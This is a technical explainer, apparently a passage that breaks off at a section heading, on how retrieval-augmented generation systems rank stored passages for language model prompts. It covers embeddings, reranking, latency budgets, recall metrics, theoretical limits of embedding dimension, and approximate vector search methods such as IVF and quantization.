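# Ranking retrieved passages for language model prompts under time limits

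## How stored passages are found, ranked and put into a prompt

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds the stored pieces of text that best match a question and copies them into the prompt, the input from which a language model writes its answer. The pieces of text are called passages (many engineers say chunks), and the model is called the generator. Companies use RAG because a model's training ends at some date and leaves out their private files, so the model alone has no information about a firm's contracts or yesterday's news.

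The search has to finish in a fraction of a second while the user waits, and the store may hold millions of passages, too many to examine closely in that time. Systems therefore rank the whole store with a fast method, then apply a slower, more accurate one to the few highest-ranked passages. If the ranking leaves out the passage with the answer, the generator's response won't draw on it but may still sound confident.

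Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the term "retrieval-augmented generation" in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They cut a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words, ranked the passages in a single stage, and trained the generator jointly with the question encoder. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, a survey by Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a simpler approach as the current default, which is to paste the passages into the prompt and leave the generator unchanged.

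### Preparing the store

In an invented example, a town library has loaded its notices and web pages into a store, and a visitor to its website types, "When did Eastbrook Library stop charging late fees?" The correct answer is 1 March 2024.

Before the visitor arrived, software had split every document into passages. A common method is to cut at a fixed length and let neighbouring passages overlap, so that a sentence at the cut usually stays whole in one of them. OpenAI's file search tool by default makes passages of 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), with an overlap of 400. Fixed-length cuts are quick, but Tang and colleagues point out that they can fall in the middle of a thought. For example, a change may be described in one passage and its date given in the next.

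An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers called its embedding. The model is a neural network trained to give texts of similar meaning similar numbers. Each embedding is a vector, which works like a set of coordinates in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The test store in *RAGMark* (2026), a benchmark that times each stage of a RAG system, has 9.2 million Wikipedia passages. At 768 numbers per passage and two bytes per number, their embeddings take up about 14 gigabytes.

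### Comparing the question with a passage

When the question arrives, the system embeds it too, with the same model or with a sibling trained alongside it. It then needs a number for how close the question lies to each passage. The simplest is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results:

q · p = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + q_d p_d

Here q is the question, p the passage and d the count of numbers in each list. The dot product rises when the two arrows point the same way, but it also rises when either arrow gets longer. Cosine similarity divides the lengths out:

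cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

Here ‖q‖ is the length of q, which is the square root of q · q. Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means the arrows point in exactly the same direction. Many systems scale every embedding to length 1 beforehand. Cosine similarity then equals the dot product, so the search only has to compute dot products.

Suppose the library's embeddings had just two numbers each, and the question came out as (4, 3), an arrow of length 5. Three passages in the store might compare with it like this:

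| Passage | Embedding | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee notice: "Eastbrook Library charges late fees of 20p a day and stops charging at £5." | (3, 4) | 24 | 0.96 |
| Opening hours: "Eastbrook Library opens at 9 a.m. on weekdays." | (5, 0) | 20 | 0.80 |
| March notice: "From 1 March 2024 borrowers pay nothing for overdue books." | (0, 5) | 15 | 0.60 |

For the fee notice, the dot product is 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24 and the cosine is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, so it ranks first. Doubling both numbers for the opening hours would raise that passage's dot product to 40, above the fee notice's, but leave its cosine at 0.80. The fee notice contains the library's name, the late fees and even something about stopping, but it does not answer the question. The March notice, which does, ranks last because it mentions neither the library nor the phrase "late fees". A keyword search would have produced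 the same error.

The numbers are invented, and real scores tend to be much closer together. In *Semantic Recall for Vector Search*, Kuffo, Tsakalidou and colleagues (2026) ran 250 general-knowledge questions against 8.8 million texts and had a language model judge whether each of the 100 texts nearest to a question was relevant. Relevant texts scored 0.77 on average and irrelevant ones 0.73. For questions with fewer than 20 relevant texts among the 100, the gap was somewhat wider, 0.77 against 0.71, but still small for deciding what goes into a prompt.

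### Why there are two stages

First-stage ranking is the fast search over the whole store. An exact search compares the question with every passage. For a store the size of *RAGMark*'s, that takes about 7 billion multiplications per question (9.2 million passages times 768 numbers each). Graphics processors can do this quickly, but the work grows in proportion to the size of the store. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) note in *RAG-Stack* that production systems therefore rely on approximate nearest-neighbour search, which uses a prepared index to skip most comparisons and may miss some of the closest vectors. Many systems also run a keyword search and merge the two lists. Either way, the first stage produces a shortlist of candidates, typically tens to hundreds of passages.

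Searching embeddings takes little computation because the system embeds each passage once, before any question arrives. The embedding model therefore had to compress the March notice into a list of numbers without knowing what people would ask about it. Tang and colleagues attribute both the method's speed and its imprecision to this lack of interaction between question and passage.

The standard reranker is a cross-encoder, a model that takes the question and one passage as a single input and outputs a relevance score. Because it processes both texts together, it can connect "pay nothing for overdue books" with the end of late fees, and match a date to a question that begins with "when". A good one would probably move the March notice to the top.

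A cross-encoder has to run on every pair of question and passage, so it can't start until someone asks the question. In *RAGMark*, a small cross-encoder on a server with two Nvidia A100 processors took about 7 milliseconds for one passage and about 24 for ten, or just under 2 milliseconds for each additional passage. At that rate, scoring all 9.2 million passages for a single question would take nearly five hours. Larger batches would shorten this a good deal, but it would still take far longer than a fraction of a second.

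A reranker can only reorder the passages it receives from the first stage. If the library's first stage passes on only two candidates, the fee notice and the opening hours, no reranker, however accurate, can recover the March notice.

### Into the prompt

After reranking, the system keeps the k highest-ranked passages, called the top-k. It looks up their original text and writes that text, not the embeddings, into the prompt along with the question and instructions, such as to answer only from the supplied material. The generator processes the whole prompt and then produces the answer token by token.

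A larger k gives a useful passage that was ranked too low a better chance of getting into the prompt, but it also makes the prompt longer and lets in more distractors. These are passages, like the fee notice, that look relevant but do not answer the question, and they can lead the generator to a wrong answer. OpenAI's tool puts at most 20 passages into the prompt by default, and OpenAI's *File search* guide warns that a lower limit saves tokens and time but may reduce answer quality. Zhang and colleagues observe that a larger k can help when a strong reranker filters the results, and can hurt when noisy passages reach a weaker generator unfiltered.

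The designer wants the prompt to contain sufficient context, a set of passages that together hold enough information to answer the question. Test sets usually approximate this with labelled gold passages, the ones known to contain the evidence. The March notice is the gold passage here. These labels depend on judgement. When Kuffo and colleagues had a second language model repeat part of the labelling, the two models agreed on 91% of the texts. They disagreed, for example, on a text for a question about when the weather is warm in Thailand. The text described most of the country as tropical and humid for most of the year. One model labelled it relevant, but the other did not because it wasn't specific enough about time.

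### The time allowed

A latency budget is the time that a designer allows for a stage or for the whole request. For the part before generation, Dallaire (2025), in *Practical RAG Evaluation*, adds up three items:

time to embed the question + time to search + time to rerank ≤ budget

The time budget limits how many candidates the reranker can score. Suppose the library allows 100 milliseconds. In *RAGMark*'s set-up, embedding and search together took up to 35 milliseconds, which leaves 65 for the reranker. If the reranker takes a fixed 5 milliseconds or so plus just under 2 per passage, it can score roughly 30 candidates, so a gold passage that the first stage ranks 40th would not be reranked. A larger, more accurate reranker would take longer per passage and could score fewer candidates.

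Even if the average delay is 100 milliseconds, some visitors would wait much longer. Engineers therefore also track tail latency, the delay of the slowest requests, usually as a percentile. A 99th percentile (p99) of 300 milliseconds means that 99 requests in 100 finish within that time. In *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving*, a draft proposal that never became a standard, Gaikwad (2026) asks for at least 1,000 measurements before anyone quotes a p99. Large stores make tail latency worse. Suppose a store is spread over 100 machines, every search has to wait for all of them, and each machine is independently slow on 1 request in 100. The chance that at least one machine is slow on a given search is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

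After the search, the generator adds its own delay. Time to first token is the time the generator takes to process the prompt and produce its first piece of output, and it grows with the number and length of the passages. The term is also used more broadly, which can make comparisons misleading. Gaikwad measures from when the user sends the request, which includes network delay, queueing and the search, whereas *RAGMark* measures at the generator alone. Only the narrower measure isolates the part of the wait that comes from processing the passages.

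MLCommons (2026), the industry body behind the MLPerf speed tests, limited the 99th percentile of time to first token for GPT-OSS 120B, an openly available model, to 2 seconds for interactive use and 3 seconds for ordinary server use. Inputs averaged 5,000 tokens, about as long as a prompt with ten of Dallaire's passages, which ran to some 500 tokens each. The MLPerf test involves no search, so a RAG system would need extra time for it, but the library's 100 milliseconds is small compared with 2 seconds. There is no standard time limit for search, and a designer who allows 200 milliseconds can rerank well over twice as many candidates as one who allows 100.

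### Two kinds of recall

People who build search indexes and people who test question answering both report a figure called recall, but they mean different things by it.

Search recall measures how well an approximate search imitates an exact one. Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis (2026), in *ANN Search*, give the usual definition, the overlap between the k vectors that the search returned and the k that really are nearest:

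search recall = (true nearest vectors returned) / k

Evidence recall measures whether the useful material arrived:

evidence recall = (gold passages in the top-k) / (all gold passages for the question)

Suppose the library's system keeps two passages and uses no reranker. The two vectors nearest the query belong to the fee notice and the opening hours, and the approximate search returns both, so search recall is 2/2. The only gold passage, the March notice, is not in the top two, so evidence recall is 0/1. A slower, more exact search would return the same two passages, because the fault is in the embeddings, which place the March notice farther from the query than the other two.

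Something like this happens with real data. For 3 of the 250 questions in the test by Kuffo and colleagues, an exact search found no relevant text among the 100 nearest, although they do not report whether the store contained any. Search recall can also fall without much effect on answers. Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis lowered it from 1.0 to 0.4 in RAG tests on five datasets, and scores for answer quality barely changed because the replacement passages were nearly as close to the question. Search recall therefore describes the index and indicates little about answers unless someone has also measured evidence recall.

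Neither kind of recall takes any notice of order within the top-k. For that, researchers mostly use nDCG@10, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results. Each result earns credit for its relevance, divided by a discount that grows with its position i:

DCG@10 = Σ relevanceᵢ / log₂(i + 1), for i from 1 to 10

Dividing by the DCG of the best possible order gives a score between 0 and 1. With a single gold passage, the score is 1.00 if that passage comes first, 0.63 if second, 0.50 if third, 0.29 if tenth and 0 if lower. The library's first stage puts the March notice third, so it scores 0.50. A reranker that received all three passages and moved the March notice to the top would raise the score to 1.00.

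Dallaire argues that the discount suits RAG badly because it was designed for people who read down a page of results and stop at some point, whereas a generator receives the whole top-k at once. With k = 10, a gold passage in third place and one in tenth place are both in the prompt, yet their scores are 0.50 and 0.29. With k = 2, a score of 0.50 can go with an evidence recall of zero, as it does in the library. The objection is sound when the only concern is whether a passage is in the prompt. It is weaker if generators make better use of some positions in the prompt than of others, an effect that Dallaire acknowledges but treats as secondary. nDCG@10 also has one remaining practical use, which is to reward placing gold passages near the top, where they stay in the prompt if the designer later cuts k to save time.

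### Wrong, unsupported, or no answer

Evaluating a generator's answer means checking whether it is true and, separately, whether the passages in the prompt support it. A statement they do not support is an unsupported output, even if it is correct. The generator may also abstain, replying that it cannot answer from what it was given. Studies that use the word "hallucination" are hard to compare, partly because the word often covers both false and unsupported statements.

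| Passages in the prompt | Generator's answer | True? | Backed by the passages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March notice | 1 March 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Fee notice, opening hours | 1 March 2024 | Yes | No |
| Fee notice, opening hours | 1 June 2019 | No | No |
| A misprinted notice with the date 1 January 2024 | 1 January 2024 | No | Yes |
| Fee notice, opening hours | "The passages do not give a date." | Abstention | Abstention |

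A correct answer without support usually comes from the generator's training or from luck. Lewis and colleagues measured something close to this on Natural Questions, a standard set of test questions. When the right answer appeared in none of the passages their system had fetched, the system still gave it 11.8% of the time. Some of those passages may have held clues to the answer, so the share of answers with no support at all was probably lower. The misprinted notice is the reverse case, in which the generator does what the designer wanted and the error is in the store.

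A test's grading method determines which of these outcomes it can distinguish. Exact match, the common method, compares the answer with a reference answer. It counts the lucky answer of 1 March 2024 as a success, and both the abstention and the invented 2019 date as failures. But abstaining is the right response when the prompt lacks sufficient context, and a missed opportunity when the prompt includes the March notice. Checking whether the passages support an answer takes more effort, because a person or another model has to compare each statement in the answer with the passages. Tang and colleagues report that the most widely used tests still score short answers by matching strings. Accuracy figures from such tests can show that worse ranking leads to fewer correct answers, but not how many of the remaining answers were invented and how many were refusals.

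## Theory: which rankings vector similarity can and cannot produce

In the library example, the March notice ranked last because the embedding model had placed it too far from the question, and a better model might have placed it closer. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) proves that, however good the model is, the number of dimensions in its embeddings limits which sets of passages a search can return. The paper also introduces a simple test, LIMIT, on which leading embedding models did very badly. Later papers accept the proof, but several dispute that it explains the bad scores.

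### Four passages on a circle

Suppose each of the library's embeddings has two numbers and length 1, so every passage is a point on a circle. The fee notice is at north, the opening hours at east, the March notice at south and a parking notice at west. Cosine similarity ranks the passages by the angle between their direction and the query's, so the top two are always neighbours on the circle. A query pointing north-east returns the fee notice and the opening hours, and a query pointing south-east returns the opening hours and the March notice.

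Four passages make six pairs, but only four of those pairs are neighbours on the circle. The fee notice and the March notice are on opposite sides, so no query returns them together, although a visitor who asks how much the library used to charge and when it stopped needs both. Swapping the March notice with the opening hours would make the two notices neighbours, but any order leaves two pairs on opposite sides.

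In three dimensions, any of the six pairs of passages can rank as the top two. If the four passages are at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, a pyramid with four identical triangular faces, and the query points midway between any two of them, those two score 0.58 and the other two score −0.58.

Even on the circle, a question that needs only one passage can have that passage ranked first, because a query identical to the passage's vector scores 1 with it and less with all the others. Retrieving more passages also helps. For example, a query pointing east has the fee notice, the opening hours and the March notice as its top three. A first stage that passes on extra candidates can therefore include a pair that it could never rank first and second.

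### The relevance matrix and its sign rank

For larger stores, Weller and colleagues write down which passages each query needs. Their relevance matrix has a row for every query and a column for every passage, with 1 for relevant and 0 for irrelevant. For the six pairs in the library it looks like this:

| Pair needed | Fee notice | Opening hours | March notice | Parking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fees, hours | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
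| Fees, March | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fees, parking | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hours, March | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hours, parking | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| March, parking | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An embedding model fills a table of the same shape with dot products. The rank of such a table is the smallest number of dimensions from which its dot products can come. Now replace each 0 in the relevance matrix with −1 and call the result S. The sign rank of S is the lowest rank of any score table that is positive wherever S has +1 and negative wherever S has −1. The number of dimensions d needed to put relevant passages first for every query then satisfies

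sign rank(S) − 1 ≤ d ≤ sign rank(S)

One dimension fewer than the sign rank may be enough, because each query can have its own cut-off score instead of zero. The library's matrix has sign rank 3, so it needs two or three dimensions. Two are not enough if all vectors have the same length, because they would then lie on a circle.

*On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (Archish S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses an older result to show that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough when each query has at most k relevant passages, so the sign rank does not keep climbing as the store grows. For pairs, passage number j gets the vector (1, j, j², j³, j⁴), and the query vector holds the five coefficients of a polynomial, so the dot product is the polynomial's value at j. A polynomial of degree four can cross zero four times, enough to be positive at any two chosen whole numbers and negative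 at all the others. A search using five-dimensional vectors could therefore return any pair from a billion passages.

No real system could use these vectors, because the scores would be almost identical. According to a formula in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026), the construction guarantees a margin of only about 7 × 10⁻²¹ for pairs from 50,000 passages, while the two-byte numbers in many vector stores keep about three significant digits. Weller and colleagues based the first version of their paper on sign rank, then moved that argument to an appendix and replaced it with a bound that has a visible score gap.

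### The bound when scores must differ visibly

Suppose all vectors have length 1 and every relevant passage must outscore every irrelevant one by at least 2γ. If some query is to return each possible set of k passages out of n, then

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of such sets. The proof packs balls into a larger ball. Any two different sets each contain a passage that the other lacks. The query for the first set has to favour one of these passages by 2γ and the query for the second set has to favour the other, which forces the two query vectors at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the queries therefore never overlap, and all of them fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes shows that there is room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of them.

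With a gap of 0.2 (γ = 0.1), returning every possible pair from a million passages takes at least 12 dimensions, every set of ten at least 52, and every set of 1,000 at least 3,296. Weller and colleagues stress the large figures, which exceed what web-scale search uses, but the sets in a RAG prompt are much smaller. For *RAGMark*'s 9.2 million passages and k = 20, the default maximum in OpenAI's tool, the formula gives a minimum of 117 dimensions, well under the 768 that such a store might have. Bangachev and colleagues proved that, up to a constant factor, k log(n/k) dimensions are also enough for the widest gap that any embedding can achieve, so the requirement grows only with the logarithm of the store's size.

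The widest achievable gap shrinks as k grows. In *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) put the ceiling at about 1/√k for a large store, which is 0.2 at k = 25 and 0.1 at k = 100. A gap of 0.2 is therefore impossible for sets of 100 or 1,000, whatever the number of dimensions. The figure of 3,296 is a lower bound for something no embedding can do, so it is a poor guide to how long vectors should be.

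### Vectors trained without text

Weller and colleagues also tested the best result that training could achieve. They gave each query and passage its own vector, without using any text, and let an optimiser adjust the vectors freely using the correct answers. They required every pair of passages to be retrievable and added passages until the optimiser could no longer get everything right. This happened at 14 passages with 5 dimensions, 120 with 20 and 626 with 45. A cubic curve fitted to these points and extended to 4,096 dimensions gives a limit of 250 million passages. They concluded that even the largest embeddings in use have too few dimensions for web search.

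The polynomial vectors undercut that conclusion because they work for any number of passages in five dimensions, so the optimiser had failed to find an arrangement that exists. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different loss function, the formula that training tries to minimise. When they replaced InfoNCE, the standard loss for text, with the sigmoid loss, the necessary dimension stayed close to five almost regardless of the number of passages, and the margins were wider. Weller and colleagues accept that this leaves open questions about what models can learn, but note that developers of text embeddings rarely use the sigmoid loss because it has worked worse for them.

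### The LIMIT test

LIMIT expresses the all-pairs matrix in plain English. Its 50,000 passages are short profiles of invented people, each listing fewer than 50 things the person likes. Its 1,000 queries have the form "Who likes quokkas?", and each has exactly two correct answers. All the correct answers come from the same 46 profiles, because 46 is the smallest number that yields more than 1,000 pairs (1,035). A smaller version of the dataset contains only those 46 profiles.

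The table gives evidence recall in per cent. Picking two of the 46 profiles at random would score about 4.

| Model | How it represents a passage | 50,000 profiles, k = 2 | 50,000 profiles, k = 100 | 46 profiles, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embed | One vector, 4,096 numbers | 0.8 | 4.8 | 19.0 |
| Gemini Embed | One vector, 3,072 numbers | 1.6 | 10.0 | 33.7 |
| Promptriever | One vector, 4,096 numbers | 3.0 | 18.9 | 54.3 |
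| GTE-ModernColBERT | One vector per token | 23.1 | 54.8 | 83.5 |
| BM25 | Keyword counts | 85.7 | 93.6 | 97.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reads query and passages together | Not tested | Not tested | 100 |

The last row uses a language model in place of a cross-encoder. Weller and colleagues put all 46 profiles and all 1,000 queries into one prompt, and the model matched every query correctly.

BM25, the standard formula for keyword search, benefits when queries repeat the exact word in the profile. When Weller and colleagues replaced words in the profiles of the small version of LIMIT with synonyms, BM25's score fell by 89% and Qwen3's by 39%. *Generative Retrieval Overcomes Limitations of Dense Retrieval but Struggles with Identifier Ambiguity* (2026) reports near-perfect LIMIT scores for models that generate a document's identifier directly and were not trained on LIMIT. But those models and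 BM25 failed on a harder version with distractors of similar meaning.

### Is dimension the cause of the low scores?

Most of the evidence suggests that models don't fail the test for lack of dimensions. Weller and colleagues' optimiser fitted the 46-profile version in 12 dimensions, yet models with thousands of dimensions failed it. Qwen3 and Promptriever both use 4,096-dimensional vectors, but one scored nearly three times as high as the other. Wang and colleagues also beat the reported single-vector scores with simple embedding methods, and conclude that a lack of room in the vector space is not the obstacle.

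Unfamiliar text is another possible cause. Weller and colleagues tested this by training a model on similar profiles with different likes, and its evidence recall at k = 10 reached only 2.8%. Archish S and colleagues raised a small Qwen3 model from 1% to 40% by training on part of LIMIT and testing on the rest. Some of that gain may come from a shortcut, because the same 46 people answer all the queries. A model can learn to rank those people first, and doing so in random order would already score 22%. Another training set, called Fresh LIMIT, gave 39% with less sign of the shortcut, so the shortcut probably doesn't explain the whole gain. However, the training lowered the model's evidence recall at k = 100 on MS MARCO, a standard web-search test, from 63% to 38%. A multi-vector model learned LIMIT almost perfectly and lost about one point on MS MARCO.

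Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, tested more directly whether the limit lies in the geometry of the vectors or in learning to produce them. They froze the passage vectors of 20 datasets and used the known gold passages to find the best query vector they could for each test query. These vectors achieved at least 95% evidence recall on nearly every dataset, even with a lightweight 768-dimensional model. The vectors that trained models produced for the same queries rarely exceeded 50% and often stayed below 25%. Fine-tuning the models improved recall on the training queries but hardly at all on new ones. On BRIGHT, whose queries require reasoning, the larger model scored 98% on its training queries and 25% on the others.

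A search engine can't compute a vector from answers it hasn't found yet, so the 95% is an upper limit that no one knows how to reach. It does show that the failure lies in turning the question into a vector. Wikum and colleagues prove that this step can be hard to learn. In the task they constructed, a small network could find every answer, but a learning method with access only to averages over its training data would need exponentially many averages to beat chance. The task is contrived, and simple algebra on individual examples solves it quickly, so the proof shows that such a barrier can exist but not whether ordinary questions pose it.

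The multi-vector model leads on LIMIT partly because it stores more numbers. It uses 128 per token, or about 12,800 for a typical LIMIT profile, three times as many as Promptriever. *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) notes that earlier work had left open whether one equally large vector would do as well. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) constructed relevance patterns for which it would not. Sets of vectors of moderate size rank these patterns correctly, but a single vector would need exponentially many numbers. Dimension can therefore be an obstacle for some kinds of relevance, even if it is a poor explanation for the LIMIT results.

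### Why scores bunch together

Even when vector similarity can produce a ranking, the order may depend on tiny differences in similarity, because distances become more alike as dimensions are added. If a query and a passage are vectors of length 1 pointing in random directions, we can rotate the axes so that the query lies along the first one. Their cosine similarity is then the passage's first coordinate. The squares of the passage's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and the cosine is typically about 1/√d from zero. This is about 0.58 in three dimensions and 0.04 in 768.

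In a store of 9.2 million such random passages, the fiftieth-nearest would be about seven times as far from the query as the nearest if the space had three dimensions, but less than 2% farther if it had 768.

Real embeddings are less extreme because texts vary in far fewer directions than their vectors have dimensions. Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis estimated this intrinsic dimension at between 7 and 32 for their datasets. If the number of passages within distance r grows as r to the power m, where m is the intrinsic dimension, the fiftieth passage is 50^(1/m) times as far away as the first. That is about 75% farther when m is 7 and 13% farther when m is 32. With a gap of only 13%, a change of wording could easily reverse the order of the two, so a rank near the top is weak evidence that a passage is better than one ranked some way below it. Because distances bunch together in this way, Dimitropoulos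 and Mamoulis proposed judging approximate search by distance ratios.

A small gap does no harm if irrelevant scores vary even less. Archish S and colleagues therefore divide the gap by the spread:

G = (mean relevant score − mean irrelevant score) / standard deviation of irrelevant scores

They found that irrelevant scores roughly follow a bell curve. If so, about 1 in 32,000 irrelevant passages would outscore a gold passage with G = 4. That gold passage would usually rank first in a store of 10,000, but in a store of 9.2 million about 290 passages would outrank it, and a first stage that passes on 100 candidates would miss it. With G = 5, fewer than three of the 9.2 million would outrank it. When Archish S and colleagues added a million web passages to SciFact, a collection of scientific abstracts, evidence recall at k = 10 fell by roughly 20% for single-vector embeddings.

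Training can widen the differences between scores. *FormBench* (2026), a search test built from formulation patents, measured how scores spread over the top 100 passages. Models trained on near-miss passages from the field had a spread of 0.18 to 0.21. General-purpose commercial embeddings had a narrower spread and scored close to zero on the test itself.

### How often questions need an impossible set

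Weller and colleagues argue that users will ask for increasingly unusual combinations of documents. For example, the query "Novels from 1849 or George Sand novels" joins two groups that otherwise have little in common, and many other groups could be joined the same way. The query comes from QUEST, a test set with 325,000 documents and 20 relevant ones per query. There are about 7 × 10⁹¹ possible sets of 20 documents, and QUEST's 3,357 queries cover a tiny fraction of them. But that count includes a vast number of sets no one would want, such as 20 documents picked at random.

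VentureBeat's *New DeepMind study reveals a hidden bottleneck in vector search* offers a practical warning sign of limited capacity, where a system keeps finding one of the relevant documents instead of the full set. The sign is ambiguous, since Wikum and colleagues saw trained models miss gold passages that a better query vector would have found. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) also treats the names that ready-made embedding models persistently fail to find as real cases of limited capacity. But simple classifiers can predict these blind spots, which is also consistent with gaps in training.

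Weller and colleagues acknowledge that the proof gives no way to predict which sets a particular model will miss. It also does not cover searches that may return a few wrong passages along with the right ones. Ordinary test sets offer little help because their queries share few relevant passages. For each query, Weller and colleagues added up how far its relevant passages overlap with those of every other query, reasoning that more overlap makes a matrix harder to represent. LIMIT averaged 28, while four ordinary test sets averaged at most 0.6. In one of the four, Natural Questions, no two queries shared a relevant passage. Perhaps users seldom ask for overlapping sets, or test makers label too few queries to reveal them because labelling is expensive. Deciding between these explanations would require a large sample of real questions to one store, with every relevant passage labelled.

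## Speed tests of approximate vector search

The limits described so far apply even to an exact search. An approximate search is faster but also misses some of the nearest passages. On an ordinary server processor, it cuts the time to search about nine million passages from well over 100 milliseconds to roughly one millisecond, and still returns about 90% of the true nearest vectors on average. Researchers disagree about whether that average is the right measure and how much the missed passages harm answers.

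### The exact scan

An exact search has to read every vector from memory for each question, which is about 14 gigabytes for the store in *RAGMark*. The arithmetic on each vector is simple, so memory speed limits the search more than calculation speed does. In *Accelerating Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Quinn, Nouri and colleagues (2024) compared a server's main processor (CPU) with an Nvidia H100 graphics processor (GPU), which has much faster memory.

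| Processor | Peak memory speed | Time to read 14 GB at peak speed | Estimated time for the whole search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | 256 GB per second | 55 ms | 175 ms |
| GPU | 3,350 GB per second | 4 ms | 35 ms |

The last column scales down Quinn and colleagues' results for a 50-gigabyte store. On that store the GPU was 5.2 times as fast as the CPU, although its memory is 13 times as fast. They explain that GPUs are inefficient at keeping track of the best results so far, and that a single search leaves much of the chip idle. The measurements in *RAGMark* fit this explanation. With the store split across two older GPUs, a search took about 7 milliseconds to find the single nearest passage and about 27 to find the nearest five. Both searches read the same 14 gigabytes, so reading can't account for the extra 20 milliseconds.

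A library that allows 100 milliseconds for everything before generation could therefore run an exact scan on a GPU but not on a CPU. But GPU memory is expensive, and a 512-gigabyte store needs eight H100s. A scan of that store on the CPU would take more than six seconds.

An exact scan looks better when many questions arrive together, because the processor can read each vector once and compare it with every question. Quinn and colleagues point out that an approximate search that reads 1% of the store for each question would read up to 64% for a batch of 64, unless the questions can share what it reads. But questions from website visitors seldom arrive together, and making the first wait for the others uses up the latency budget.

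### Searching only some clusters

The simplest way to avoid the scan is to sort the vectors into clusters beforehand, a method called IVF (short for inverted file). An algorithm such as k-means places a chosen number of centre points, or centroids, among the vectors. It assigns each vector to the nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the average of its vectors, and repeats. When a question arrives, the search takes three steps:

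1. Compare the question with every centroid.
2. Choose the few clusters whose centroids are nearest.
3. Compare the question with every vector in those clusters and return the closest.

In *Towards Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divided 8.8 million web passages from MS MARCO into 4,000 clusters. With the same number of clusters, *RAGMark*'s store would have about 2,300 passages in each. Searching 40 clusters would take 4,000 + 40 × 2,300 = 96,000 comparisons, about 1% of a full scan.

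The search misses a passage if it doesn't open that passage's cluster. Suppose the library's store has one cluster about charges and another about borrowing. A notice about charges for borrowers could belong to either, but k-means puts it in only one. If the notice is in the borrowing cluster and the search opens only the charges cluster, the search won't find it, however close it is to the question.

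The number of clusters searched, which most software calls n_probe, controls the trade-off between speed and recall. Wang and colleagues varied it on a store of 10 million image vectors in 10,000 clusters. Raising it from 1 to 8 increased the share of queries that found at least one of their ten true neighbours from 75% to 98%. Raising it from 64 to 1,024 increased the share that found at least nine of the ten from 84% to 99.85%, but cut throughput from 3,395 queries a second to 218, almost exactly in proportion to the extra clusters.

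Clusters also allow most of the store to stay on a solid-state drive, which costs about 10 cents a gigabyte, compared with about $3 for main memory, according to *REIS* (Chen, Kakolyris and colleagues, 2025). SPANN, for example, keeps only the centroids in memory. But Chen and colleagues found little gain in speed when they tested it on the 5.3 million passages of HotpotQA, a test whose questions need evidence from several places. To reach a search recall of 0.92, they had to use 24% of all the vectors as centroids, and SPANN was then only 22% faster than an exhaustive search.

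### Compressing the vectors

Quantization stores each vector in fewer bytes, so a search reads less data. Scalar quantization divides the range of each number in the vector into steps and stores the index of the step. With 256 steps, each index fits in one byte.

Product quantization cuts each passage's vector into short pieces and replaces each piece with the number of the most similar entry in a prepared list. For example, a 768-number vector can be cut into 96 pieces of eight numbers. If each list has 256 entries, one byte identifies an entry, so the whole vector fits in 96 bytes. When a question arrives, the search computes how well each piece of the question's vector matches every entry in the corresponding list. It then scores a passage by looking up 96 of these results and adding them.

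One-bit quantization records only whether each number in a vector is above or below zero. The search then compares two vectors by counting the positions where their bits differ, which processors do quickly. A refined version called RaBitQ first applies the same random rotation to all the vectors. Its guaranteed error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions, so it suits long vectors.

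| Storage | Bytes per vector | 9.2 million vectors | Time to read at 256 GB per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bytes per number | 1,536 | 14.1 GB | 55 ms |
| Scalar, one byte per number | 768 | 7.1 GB | 28 ms |
| Product, 96 pieces | 96 | 0.9 GB | 3 ms |
| One bit per number | 96 | 0.9 GB | 3 ms |

Distances between compressed vectors are inexact, so search systems usually collect more candidates than they need and rescore them with more precise vectors. The number of rescored candidates is then the main setting that trades speed for search recall. In their MS MARCO tests of ScaNN, Google's index of clustered and compressed vectors, Wang and colleagues rescored 150 candidates to obtain ten results.

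Rescoring recovers most of the recall lost to compression. On a Wikipedia store with 41.5 million entries, Chen and colleagues reached a search recall of up to 0.99 with uncompressed IVF, 0.97 with one-bit vectors and 0.96 with product quantization. The one-bit version was much faster than the uncompressed one, but product quantization was slower. Compressing the vectors does not shrink the passages' text, which made up 9 of the 14 gigabytes that the system had to load after one-bit quantization.

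Compression can also fail completely. Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis tested SymphonyQG, which uses compressed vectors to steer a graph search, on 260,000 texts, each represented by a vector of 3,072 numbers. Its recall was close to zero at every setting they tried, because compression distorted the distances and the search followed the wrong paths. On most of their other datasets, SymphonyQG was the fastest of the five methods they compared.

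### Following links through a graph

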